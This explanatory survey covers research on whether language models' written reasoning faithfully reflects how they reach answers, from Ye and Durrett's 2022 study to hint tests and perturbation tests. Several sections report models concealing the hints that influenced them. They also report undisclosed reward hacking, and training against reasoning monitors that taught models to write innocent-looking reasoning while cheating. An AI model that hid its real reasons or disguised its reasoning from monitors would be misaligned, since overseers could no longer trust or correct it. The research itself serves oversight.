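# Xi Ye and Greg Durrett's 2022 study of unreliable explanations and the later debate on chain-of-thought faithfulness

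## What Ye and Durrett tested in 2022 and what they found

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. It can write reasons for its answers in prose so fluent that readers easily take them for an account of how the model reached those answers. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. Faithfulness matters to AI safety because developers hope to catch a model's mistakes, or more serious problems, by reading what it writes before it answers.

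In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (2022), a paper for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Xi Ye and Greg Durrett asked whether writing explanations makes a model more accurate, whether the explanations agree with the text in the prompt, and whether the answers follow from the explanations. Ye was then Durrett's doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin and is now an assistant professor of computing science at the University of Alberta.

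### Few-shot prompts, with and without reasons

In few-shot prompting, the user writes a prompt with some solved examples and a new problem, and the model continues the pattern without being retrained. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, describes prompts with as many examples as will fit, typically 10 to 100.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps before the answer, to each solved problem in their prompts. The model then wrote its own steps for a new problem. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM 540B set a record on a benchmark of math word problems.

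Ye and Durrett wanted to know whether this success carries over to reasoning about a passage of text. In one of their passages, Mary hangs out with Danielle, James hangs out with Thomas, Christopher agrees with Kevin, and Tiffany agrees with Matthew. Danielle and Kevin are students, and Thomas and Matthew are plumbers. The question is who hangs out with a student.

Ye and Durrett compared a plain few-shot prompt with two ways of adding an explanation. In the plain prompt, the solved example ends with only the answer, "Mary". In explain-then-predict, the example gives the reason before the answer (Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle). In predict-then-explain, it gives the same reason after the answer, following the word "because".

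A language model writes from left to right, and each word depends on the text before it. The model's explanation can therefore influence its answer only if the explanation comes first, as in chain-of-thought prompting. When the answer comes first, the explanations in the solved examples may still affect it.

### Three datasets, four models

The passage about Mary belongs to SYNTH, a dataset that Ye and Durrett generated from templates. Each passage combines two verbs and two professions in all four possible ways, so each clue fits two people. Here, two people hang out with somebody and two people are students, but only Mary hangs out with a student. A model that uses only the verb has to guess between Mary and James. In *Lecture 12* of a 2023 university course, Durrett therefore said that surface heuristics could score 50%.

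Each ADVHOTPOT question requires combining information from two paragraphs, with two misleading paragraphs mixed in. Ye and Durrett chose the questions so that InstructGPT had answered half of them correctly without explanations. Scores near 50% on this dataset therefore partly reflect that choice. In E-SNLI, the model is given a premise and must label a second statement as true, false or neither. For instance, if the premise is that a person in black is bowling, the statement that the person is a girl is neither true nor false.

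Each test set had 250 examples, largely because repeating the accuracy experiments on a single model cost roughly $1,200. The prompts contained 16 solved examples for SYNTH, 6 for ADVHOTPOT and 32 for E-SNLI. The four models were OPT, with 175 billion parameters, and three from OpenAI: the original GPT-3, InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) and the newer text-davinci-002. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over several choices of prompt examples.

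| Model | Prompt | SYNTH | ADVHOTPOT | E-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | No explanation | 40.5 | 49.7 | 44.0 |
| | Explain-then-predict | 29.6 | 52.6 | 39.3 |
| | Predict-then-explain | 40.2 | 43.3 | 43.4 |
| GPT-3 | No explanation | 49.5 | 49.1 | 43.3 |
| | Explain-then-predict | 47.1 | 54.1 | 40.4 |
| | Predict-then-explain | 51.3 | 48.7 | 48.7 |
| InstructGPT | No explanation | 54.8 | 53.2 | 56.8 |
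| | Explain-then-predict | 58.5 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| | Predict-then-explain | 53.6 | 51.5 | 59.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | No explanation | 72.0 | 77.7 | 69.1 |
| | Explain-then-predict | 86.9 | 82.4 | 75.6 |
| | Predict-then-explain | 81.1 | 77.2 | 69.4 |

(A sentence in the paper's text gives InstructGPT's gain on ADVHOTPOT as 56.8 to 59.4. Those are the E-SNLI figures. The paper's own results table has 53.2 to 58.2, and so does a chart in Durrett's lecture.)

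Explanations helped three of the four models little. InstructGPT's rise from 54.8 to 58.5 on SYNTH is only slightly larger than the variation between sets of prompt examples. On E-SNLI, explaining before answering lowered the same model's score by 15 points. Only text-davinci-002 gained clearly, from 72.0 to 86.9 on SYNTH. Ye and Durrett declined to build on that result because OpenAI had not published how the model differed from InstructGPT. The experiment has since become harder to repeat on the same systems because OpenAI announced that all three of its models would be unavailable from January 4, 2024.

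Explanations helped much less in this study than in earlier work. Ye and Durrett argue that this is because the big gains had come on tasks that resemble running a program, such as adding integers, whereas their own tasks depend on reading a passage correctly. They also tried putting "Let's think step by step" before the example explanations, but it made no significant difference to GPT-3 or InstructGPT.

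### Factual and consistent explanations

The better-known part of the study concerns the explanations themselves. Ye and Durrett scored them on two properties.

Factuality is agreement with the text in the prompt. Ye (2023), in *Effective Use of Explanations in Few-Shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, gives the example of a question about the nationality of the photographer who did the artwork for a single. The passage describes the photographer, Yelena Yemchuk, as Ukrainian. The model wrote that she is Croatian and answered "Croatian". It could have found that word in a decoy paragraph about someone else.

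That explanation is nonfactual but consistent, meaning that the answer follows from the explanation as a human reads it. InstructGPT gave an inconsistent explanation when asked who was older, George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson. It correctly copied from the passage that Atzerodt was born in 1835 and Johnson in 1808, but then answered Atzerodt.

Ye and Durrett used a few rules to score explanations on SYNTH. An explanation counts as factual if both of its sentences appear word for word in the passage. It counts as consistent if the two sentences link up, match the verb and profession in the question, and lead to the person named in the answer. On the other two datasets, Ye and Durrett judged InstructGPT's explanations by hand. They did not score factuality on E-SNLI, where explanations often rely on common sense that the premise neither confirms nor contradicts.

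The next table uses a single set of prompt examples, so its accuracy figures differ a little from the averages above. "Match" is the share of cases in which a factual explanation comes with a right answer or a nonfactual one comes with a wrong answer. The last column, calculated from the accuracy figures, is the score for ignoring the explanations and always guessing that the answer is right, or always that it is wrong, whichever is more common.

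| Model and dataset | Order | Accuracy | Factual | Consistent | Match | Commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, SYNTH | Explain first | 58.4 | 72.8 | 64.8 | 66.5 | 58.4 |
| InstructGPT, SYNTH | Predict first | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 | 89.6 | 54.8 |
| InstructGPT, ADVHOTPOT | Explain first | 62.0 | 79.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 62.0 |
| InstructGPT, ADVHOTPOT | Predict first | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 | 77.6 | 54.0 |
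| InstructGPT, E-SNLI | Predict first | 62.0 | – | 98.8 | – | 62.0 |
| OPT, SYNTH | Explain first | 30.0 | 77.2 | 47.2 | 45.6 | 70.0 |
| OPT, SYNTH | Predict first | 39.6 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 69.2 | 60.4 |
| GPT-3, SYNTH | Explain first | 46.8 | 59.2 | 64.8 | 66.8 | 53.2 |
| GPT-3, SYNTH | Predict first | 52.4 | 52.4 | 83.2 | 78.4 | 52.4 |
| text-davinci-002, SYNTH | Explain first | 86.0 | 91.6 | 85.2 | 91.2 | 86.0 |
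| text-davinci-002, SYNTH | Predict first | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 | 95.8 | 81.6 |

Ye and Durrett conclude that, "with the right prompt structure", models tend to write explanations that fit their answers but are less likely to fit the facts. The clearest case is InstructGPT on SYNTH with the answer first, where 95.2% of explanations were consistent and only 51.6% were factual. When the explanation came first, as it does in chain-of-thought prompting, the pattern on SYNTH reversed for three of the four models. InstructGPT's explanations were consistent only 64.8% of the time, less often than they were factual, and the explanations from OPT and text-davinci-002 were also more often factual than consistent.

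These figures changed a lot with the wording of the examples, so it would be unwise to treat them as fixed traits of the model. In an appendix, Ye and Durrett swapped the two sentences of each SYNTH explanation, so that "Mary hangs out with Danielle" came before "Danielle is a student". When InstructGPT explained before answering, the swap raised its consistency from 64.8% to 97.6% and lowered its factuality from 72.8% to 53.6%. The structure of the passages may explain this. An explanation that starts with a profession can start with the wrong student, Kevin. The only other fact about Kevin in the passage is that Christopher agrees with him, so both sentences are true but do not answer the question. An explanation that starts with the right verb can go wrong only on the profession, and that mistake makes a sentence false.

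### Using bad explanations to catch wrong answers

Flawed explanations were useful because a nonfactual explanation often came with a wrong answer. When InstructGPT gave its answer before its explanation on SYNTH, the explanation's factuality matched the answer's correctness in 89.6% of cases, compared with 54.8% for always guessing the more common outcome. The published rates imply that 120 of the 129 factual explanations came with a right answer, and 104 of the 121 nonfactual ones came with a wrong answer.

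In SYNTH, only one person in each passage fits the question, so an explanation that is both factual and consistent must lead to the right answer. Nearly all the explanations were consistent, so nearly all the wrong answers had to come with a false statement.

Factuality was a poor signal of correctness when explanations were often inconsistent. When OPT gave its explanations first on SYNTH, they were consistent less than half the time. Factuality matched correctness in 45.6% of cases, far below the 70% achieved by always guessing "wrong". A nonfactual explanation still suggested a wrong answer, since 48 of 57 came with one. But a factual explanation was little evidence of a correct answer, since 127 of 193 came with wrong ones. Of the ten settings with a factuality score, this was the only one in which the signal was less accurate than the simple guess. ADVHOTPOT, whose text is more natural,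 provides better evidence that the signal is more than an artefact of the templates. There, it beat the simple guess by 18 and 23.6 points.

Consistency was a weaker guide. On E-SNLI it matched correctness 62.0% of the time, exactly the score of always guessing "right".

Ye and Durrett first used factuality to select answers on SYNTH. With the answer-first prompt, they took InstructGPT's five most likely outputs, the most that OpenAI's interface would return. They checked these in order of likelihood and chose the first answer whose explanation had both of its sentences in the passage. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%.

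Exact matching works only where explanations copy the passage word for word. For the other datasets Ye and Durrett trained a calibrator, a small model that adjusts another model's answer probabilities or confidence. Its formula is

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b).

On E-SNLI, *p* holds the language model's three probabilities for true, false and neither, and *v* is a single score for the explanation. Together they form [*p*; *v*], a list of four numbers. Training sets the weights *W* and the offsets *b*, fifteen numbers in all, and softmax turns *W*[*p*; *v*] + *b* into three new probabilities. These can rank the labels differently, so the calibrator can change the answer as well as the confidence in it.

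The score *v* is the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the premise. Ye and Durrett call word overlap a weak signal of whether an explanation is correct. In the Yemchuk example, the explanation "Yelena Yemchuk is a Croatian photographer" is wrong even though only one of its words is missing from the premise.

With 128 labelled examples, the calibrator raised InstructGPT's accuracy on E-SNLI to 68.5%, from 56.8% for plain few-shot prompting. Asking for an explanation after the answer added 2.6 points, bringing accuracy to 59.4%, and a calibrator that used only the probabilities added another 6, bringing it to 65.4%. Only the remaining 3.1 points came from scoring the explanations, and with 32 labelled examples the explanation score added nothing. On ADVHOTPOT, a similar calibrator adjusted InstructGPT's confidence so that the model could decline the questions it was most likely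 to get wrong. Average accuracy across different shares of questions answered rose from 64.4 to 68.8.

None of this requires the explanations to be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, had already illustrated this with a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the system without learning anything about how it reaches its answers.

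### How far the findings bear on faithfulness

Ye and Durrett closed by warning that explanations in good English look convincing and may lead people to believe wrong answers, and they thought this should make anyone deploying the technology hesitate. They also cautioned that the model's internal "reasoning" "does not always align with explanations that it generates", citing their consistency results as evidence.

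The second caution is about faithfulness, and consistency is an odd measure to base it on. When Ye and Durrett define consistency, they liken it to plausibility as Jacovi and Goldberg describe it in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a human reader, regardless of what produced the answer. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg insist on separating plausibility from faithfulness. They argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality measures plausibility and should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

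Still, if the answer does not follow from the stated reasons, the model did not reach it by a sound inference from them. In the question about Atzerodt and Johnson, for example, the answer may have come from somewhere else, with the birth dates playing no part. Or the model may have used the dates but compared them the wrong way round, in which case the explanation accurately describes the model's bad reasoning. Ye and Durrett's caution holds without qualification only in the first case, and their data do not distinguish between the two.

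When an explanation is consistent with the answer, it is harder to tell whether it reflects how the model reached that answer. In another SYNTH passage, Tiffany calls Nicholas, a musician, and Matthew calls Richard, a governor. Asked who calls a governor, the model answered Tiffany, because Nicholas is a governor. It may have mixed up Nicholas's profession and answered accordingly, in which case the explanation is false about the passage but faithful to the model's process. Or it may have picked Tiffany based on the verb and then supplied the profession the question needed. The explanation would read the same either way, and InstructGPT's accuracy of about 55% on SYNTH, little better than chance between the two callers, is compatible with both possibilities.

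An explanation that comes before the answer can still be unfaithful. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg examined systems that first select a piece of the input as evidence and then predict from that piece alone. They pointed out that the selection step may have already determined an answer and selected evidence to fit it. They were writing about highlighted words, but the concern applies equally to a written chain of thought, which may be post-hoc reasoning, meaning reasoning written after the answer is already settled.

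Durrett made the same distinction in the 2023 lecture, reporting the factuality and consistency results and separately listing, among the drawbacks of text explanations, that it is hard to know whether they faithfully reflect what a model is doing. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as something researchers can assess only through proxies, since nobody can observe the decision process directly, and warns that different proxies may capture different aspects of it.

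One such proxy, proposed in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), is whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. In the Tiffany example, one could keep the passage and ask who calls a musician. If the model really had treated Nicholas as a governor, it should no longer answer "Tiffany". If it had relied on the verb alone, it would be as likely to give that answer as before. Ye and Durrett did not ask follow-up questions of this kind. They compared each explanation only with the passage and the answer.

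## Turpin et al. and the tests for influences that a model does not mention

In the Tiffany example, the explanation reads the same whether the model reasoned to the answer or picked an answer first and then found a reason for it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues avoided this problem by adding their own influence to the prompt, a cue that favoured one answer. They then checked whether the model became more likely to give that answer and whether its chain of thought mentioned the cue.

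Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe one version of the test, run on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in multiple-choice prompts so that the correct one always had the same letter, such as B. The models then often chose that letter. Even when it was wrong, they gave detailed reasons for it and never mentioned the ordering. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 36% on a suite of tasks. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that other cues presented an answer as a supposed expert's suggestion.

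Ye and Durrett's two measures would not detect an influence that the model does not mention. Its reasoning can agree with the prompt (factuality) and lead to the answer (consistency) while leaving out whatever decided the answer.

Barez and colleagues cite an example from Lindsey and colleagues, who gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer is 4. The model wrote that a cosine was 0.8 and derived 4 from it. The answer follows from these steps, and a reader who did not check the cosine would find them convincing. But when Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation inside the model, they found that it had started from 4 and divided by 5 to get 0.8. The written reasoning is unfaithful because it presents the derivation in the wrong direction.

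Tracing a model's internal computation is expensive and hard to do at scale. A hint test needs only the model's outputs. The researcher asks each question with and without the hint and keeps the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option. The score is

rate = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (all switched answers).

The test excludes cases in which the model ignores the hint, since there is no influence to mention. When a model gives two options similar probabilities, its answer may switch to the hinted one by chance, and a simple version of the test would then count its explanation as unfaithful for not mentioning the hint.

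### How often reasoning models mention a hint

GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 wrote out steps because they were prompted to. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, became common from late 2024. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added six types of hint, some right and some wrong, to questions from MMLU and GPQA, two multiple-choice benchmarks. One type attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another put it in fake metadata. A third stated that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system, gave the answer, and left the model to decide whether to use it.

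According to Anthropic's summary of the study, Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, averaged across the types of hint. For the group that included the unauthorized-access hint, Claude mentioned it 41% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 19%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was on average substantially longer, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Anthropic also cautions that the questions were too easy to require a chain of thought. On harder tasks, a model may have to write down what it is relying on.

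These rates are low, but reasoning models still seem to do better than their predecessors. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned cues significantly more often than other models. Barez and colleagues cite two of Chua and Evans's figures, 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

Young extended the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Young used 498 questions from the same two benchmarks and six similar types of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The five types that add text to the prompt switched the answer in 10,276 runs, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning in those runs acknowledged the hint. It did in 69.7% of them overall, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

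Size did not predict the rate. Young fitted a straight line to the rates against the logarithm of each model's active parameters (those it uses for any one piece of text), and size accounted for about 7% of the variation between models (R² = 0.07). Two models with 32 billion parameters, QwQ-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think, scored 56.3% and 81.0%. This is weak evidence that size has no effect, because there were about a dozen models and their developers trained them differently, but it does rule out a simple pattern in which bigger models are more open about hints, or less.

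DeepSeek-R1 appears in all three studies, with rates of 39%, 59% and 74.8%. Chen and colleagues and Young both count only cases in which the model used the hint, so the choice of cases does not explain the gap between 39% and 74.8%. Young names three likely causes. The newer hints were more explicit. For example, the unauthorized-access hint now told the model to use the information. The judge applied a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the studies.

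The two studies also average differently. Chen and colleagues averaged across types of hint, whereas Young pooled all switched answers, which gives more weight to the hints that changed answers most often. The models also acknowledged most of these hints often. Giving Young's five types equal weight lowers the overall acknowledgment rate from 69.7% to 63.3%, so the averaging method explains only a little of the difference between the studies.

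The choice of judge matters much more. Young scored the same responses with a second method, which searched for telltale phrases and passed only unclear cases to a panel of three language models. DeepSeek-R1's rate by that method was 94.8%. The next table gives the rates from both methods, in percent, by type of hint.

| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Claude as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
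|---|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer before | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorized access revealed this answer | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Young concludes from the Claude column that models acknowledge social pressure (the first two rows) less readily than rule-breaking (the last two). The phrase-search column does not support this, because the professor's opinion has the highest rate in it. Claude judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while the phrase search counted any mention of it. A response that mentions the professor but argues for the answer on other grounds could therefore count as an acknowledgment in the phrase search but not in Claude's judgment.

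The ranking of models also changes between the two methods, although Young writes that it stays stable. Qwen3.5-27B moves from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth, while Seed-1.6-Flash comes last in both. Readers can therefore learn little about a model from a single percentage on a hint test unless they know which hints and judge were used.

The result also depends on which part of the output the judge reads. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. In 55.4% of 10,506 cases, those words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. They appeared in both in 32.4% of cases and in neither in 11.8%. The gap is approximate because the word lists included ordinary terms such as "source" and "evaluation", which a long chain of thought may contain for other reasons.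 Even so, a reader of only the final answer will miss many influences that the reasoning mentions.

### Is an omission the same as unfaithfulness?

Hint tests count a model's reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses incompleteness with unfaithfulness. (They chose the title in reply to an earlier version of the paper by Barez and colleagues.) A language model computes many things in parallel, and a few paragraphs of English have to leave most of them out. Reasoning that omits the hint may still accurately describe the part of the process it covers.

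Zaman and Srivastava first ran hint tests on three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched its answer, it did not mention the hint. The researchers then applied other tests to those same cases, deleting the reasoning or making the model unlearn individual steps. For some models, more than half of the cases now counted as faithful.

Next they asked whether a model would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and estimated how likely it is that at least one of *k* responses mentions the hint. If *n* responses adopt the hinted answer and *c* of those mention the hint, the estimate for that question is

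1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. For the professor hint, Google's Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 90% at *k* = 16, while the two Llama models stayed below 50%. For hints in the metadata, or black squares that marked an option, extra responses made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning every time and that the model only sometimes says so.

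This evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimate can never fall as *k* grows, whatever the reason for the omissions. If every question has the same rate, a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 responses corresponds to a mention in only about 13% of single responses. Anyone overseeing a model usually reads one response, so the 13% is the more relevant figure. The flat results for the other two hints would also be expected if the models almost never mention those hints.

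Another of their experiments is more telling. Zaman and Srivastava took reasoning that a model had written under the influence of the hint, without mentioning it, and attached it to the original question with the hint removed. If such reasoning were only decoration, it should not move the answer. They measured

indirect effect = E[p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)],

where *p* is the probability of the hinted answer, *x* is the question without the hint, *c* is the reasoning that the model wrote for it, *c_h* is the reasoning that it wrote with the hint present, and E is the average over questions. For the professor hint, the effect differed significantly from zero for all three models on all three datasets.

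So the hint influenced the answer partly through the reasoning, which means the reasoning was not purely post-hoc. It could still be unfaithful, because a made-up but persuasive argument for the hinted option would also push the answer toward that option.

In the latest version of their paper, from November 2026, Barez and colleagues note in one sentence the warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, and reply that any notable degree of it remains a dangerous risk. This leaves open how far the published rates can be trusted. Their definition of faithfulness is a better answer. It requires a chain of thought to disclose every critical cause of the answer, but not every internal computation. In a hint test, the hint is a critical cause by design, since the answer changes when the researcher adds it. By this definition, reasoning that omits the hint is unfaithful, even if the rest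 is accurate.

Part of the dispute is therefore about terminology. The omission does the same harm, whatever it is called, to someone who reads the reasoning to find out whether a model used a leaked answer key. But leaving something out is different from giving a false account, as the model did with the trigonometry problem, and a hint test scores both the same way.

Barez and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers about chains of thought and estimated that 21.7% contain methods or safety arguments that would fail if the reasoning were unfaithful.

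### What training does to the reasoning

Chen and colleagues tried to raise the rate at which Claude mentions hints by training an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and coding problems and rewarding correct answers. They expected this to make the model rely more on its chain of thought and therefore mention hints more often. The rate rose at first, by a relative 63% on MMLU and 41% on GPQA, but then levelled off at 28% and 20% despite much more training.

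They also rewarded the model for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. This is a simple case of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. The model learned to take the shortcut more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Anthropic gives the example of a question about which of red meat, dietary fat, fish and obesity increases cancer risk. The hint points to fish, and the model argues at length for fish without mentioning the hint.

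Rewards that depend on the reasoning can do more damage than those rewards, which depended only on the answer. Barez and colleagues cite work by Baker and colleagues, who trained models against a monitor that read their chains of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, has since described a similar effect. To estimate what happens when training acts directly on a model's chain of thought, Google analysed a small existing run that was not part of any production model. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training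 to 36.4% at the end.

These percentages are shares of the shortcuts, not of all tasks, and they count what the model left out, whereas the hint tests count what it mentioned. Nobody planted these shortcuts as a test, so the result is less contrived than those of the hint studies. Google also did a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the direct pressure on the reasoning caused the decline.

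## Lanham et al. and the tests of whether answers depend on the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues kept the question the same, changed the model's reasoning, and checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer whatever its chain of thought contains, the chain of thought probably did not produce the answer. Hint tests change the question instead and check whether the reasoning mentions the change.

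In one of their questions, 30% of a fictional people, the Huhulians, own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model had to find the percentage of all Huhulians who have at least four. It multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and chose 7.2% from five options. The researchers asked for the final answer in a separate message after the reasoning, so they could alter the reasoning in between.

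### Four ways to change the reasoning

In the early-answering test, Lanham and colleagues cut the model's reasoning off after each sentence, or left it out entirely, and asked for the answer. If the model already chooses 7.2% after writing only that 30% of Huhulians own a television, the multiplication it would have written next does not affect its answer, which suggests that the reasoning is post-hoc.

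The adding-mistakes test checks for the same failure. Another language model rewrote one sentence of the reasoning to include an error, and the original model continued from there. In the Huhulians problem, the altered sentence gave the share of owners with four or more televisions as 20% instead of 24%. The model then calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The answer changed, so the model had evidently used the reasoning.

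Lanham and colleagues give this as an example of a model choosing the closest option, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is. Had the model chosen 7.2%, its original answer, the test would have counted the reasoning as ignored, even though the model had followed it to 6%. The test also counts the reasoning as ignored if a model notices the inserted error and corrects it in the next sentence.

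An answer could also depend on information hidden from readers in the wording or punctuation of the reasoning. A model might encode information this way because, for example, training penalised long answers or certain content. The paraphrasing test checks for this. A language model that had not seen the question reworded the beginning of the reasoning, and the original model finished it. Accuracy should have fallen if the exact wording carried hidden information, but it barely changed on almost all tasks.

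Lanham and colleagues used the filler-token test to check whether chains of thought help only by giving the model more computation before it answers. A model computes something for every piece of text it processes, so a longer chain of thought means more computation, whatever the words say. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain of thought for the question. Accuracy did not rise, and on some tasks it fell slightly, so extra computation alone does not explain why chains of thought help. The result is less informative about what a model does while it writes real sentences, because a long row of dots is unlike most of the text it was trained on.

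### How much the tasks differ

Lanham and colleagues tested a 175-billion-parameter model trained to be a helpful assistant. They gave it eight multiple-choice tasks and collected 100 samples of reasoning for each question, averaging four sentences per sample.

They summarised the early-answering results as an area over the curve. The curve shows how often the model's early answer matches the answer it gives after the full reasoning. In symbols, the area is

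∫₀¹ (1 − m(s)) ds,

where *s* is the share of the reasoning that the model has seen and *m*(*s*) is the share of early answers that match. A score of 0 means that the answer is the same wherever the researchers cut. AQuA's score of 0.44 means that, averaged over the cutting points, the early answer differs from the final one 44% of the time. For the adding-mistakes test, *s* is the share of the reasoning that comes before the mistake.

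| Task | Content | Early answering | Adding mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning (%) | Accuracy with reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28 | 43 |
| LogiQA | Logic questions from a civil-service exam | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42 | 43 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68 | 71 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing how a text continues | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71 | 66 |
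| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite misconceptions | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59 | 63 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary-school science | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82 | 84 |
| ARC Challenge | Harder grade-school science | 0.05 | 0.11 | 88 | 90 |
| ARC Easy | Grade-school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96 | 96 |

On AQuA, the source of the Huhulians problem, reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time, compared with less than 10% of the time on OpenBookQA and the two ARC tasks.

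A model's answers can depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves accuracy. On LogiQA, reasoning raised accuracy by only one point, yet the task had the second-highest score on the early-answering test. The reasoning must have changed many answers, replacing right ones with wrong ones almost as often as the reverse.

The low score on ARC Easy is largely due to the model's accuracy, which was 96% both with and without reasoning. Two sets of answers with 4% errors each can differ on at most 8% of questions, so the score could not have been high, however the model used its reasoning.

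An unchanged answer shows only that the model did not need to write its reasoning down, not that the reasoning is false. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that post-hoc reasoning can be faithful. In one of their addition problems, the model adds 264 and 964 by splitting off the hundreds. A model that can do this sum without writing out the steps will answer 1,228 even if they are removed. It may have split off the hundreds internally too, in which case the written steps describe its method correctly, or it may have used another method.

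### The claim that larger models are less faithful

Lanham and colleagues then compared models of different sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. To save computation, they measured only how often each model gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. The 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model on seven of the eight tasks, and more often than any other size on six. Models with fewer than 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from reasoning, perhaps because they were unable to use it.

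To control the difficulty, the researchers also gave the models sums of 2 to 16 numbers with two or three digits each. Models of any given size gave the same answer with and without reasoning more often on easier sums. Larger models also did so more often, which Lanham and colleagues call inverse scaling, meaning a measured property gets worse as models get larger. They suggest that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model than the best available.

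That advice assumes that the same-answer rate measures faithfulness. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, tested the assumption on three families of open models. They write the rate as

U = (1/|D|) Σ 1[NoCoT(x) = CoT(x)],

where the sum runs over the |*D*| questions in a dataset, and the bracket counts 1 if the model's answer to question *x* is the same with and without a chain of thought. A higher *U* is supposed to mean less faithful reasoning.

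A weak model can get a high *U* simply by preferring one letter. Bentham and colleagues therefore measured how often a model without a chain of thought picks the same letter after they shuffle the options:

N = (1/|D|) Σ 1[NoCoT(x) = NoCoT(x̃)],

where *x̃* is the question with its options in random order. Their normalized score is *U*/*N*.

In an invented example, a small model nearly always picks "A". It gives the same letter with and without reasoning on 90% of questions, and the same letter after the answer options are shuffled on 90%, so its normalized score is 0.90 / 0.90 = 1.0. A capable model gives the same answer with and without reasoning on 80% of questions. After shuffling, it follows the right option to its new letter, so it gives the same letter on only 30%, and its normalized score is 0.80 / 0.30 = 2.7. Normalization therefore reverses the original order and makes the capable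 model look less faithful than the small one.

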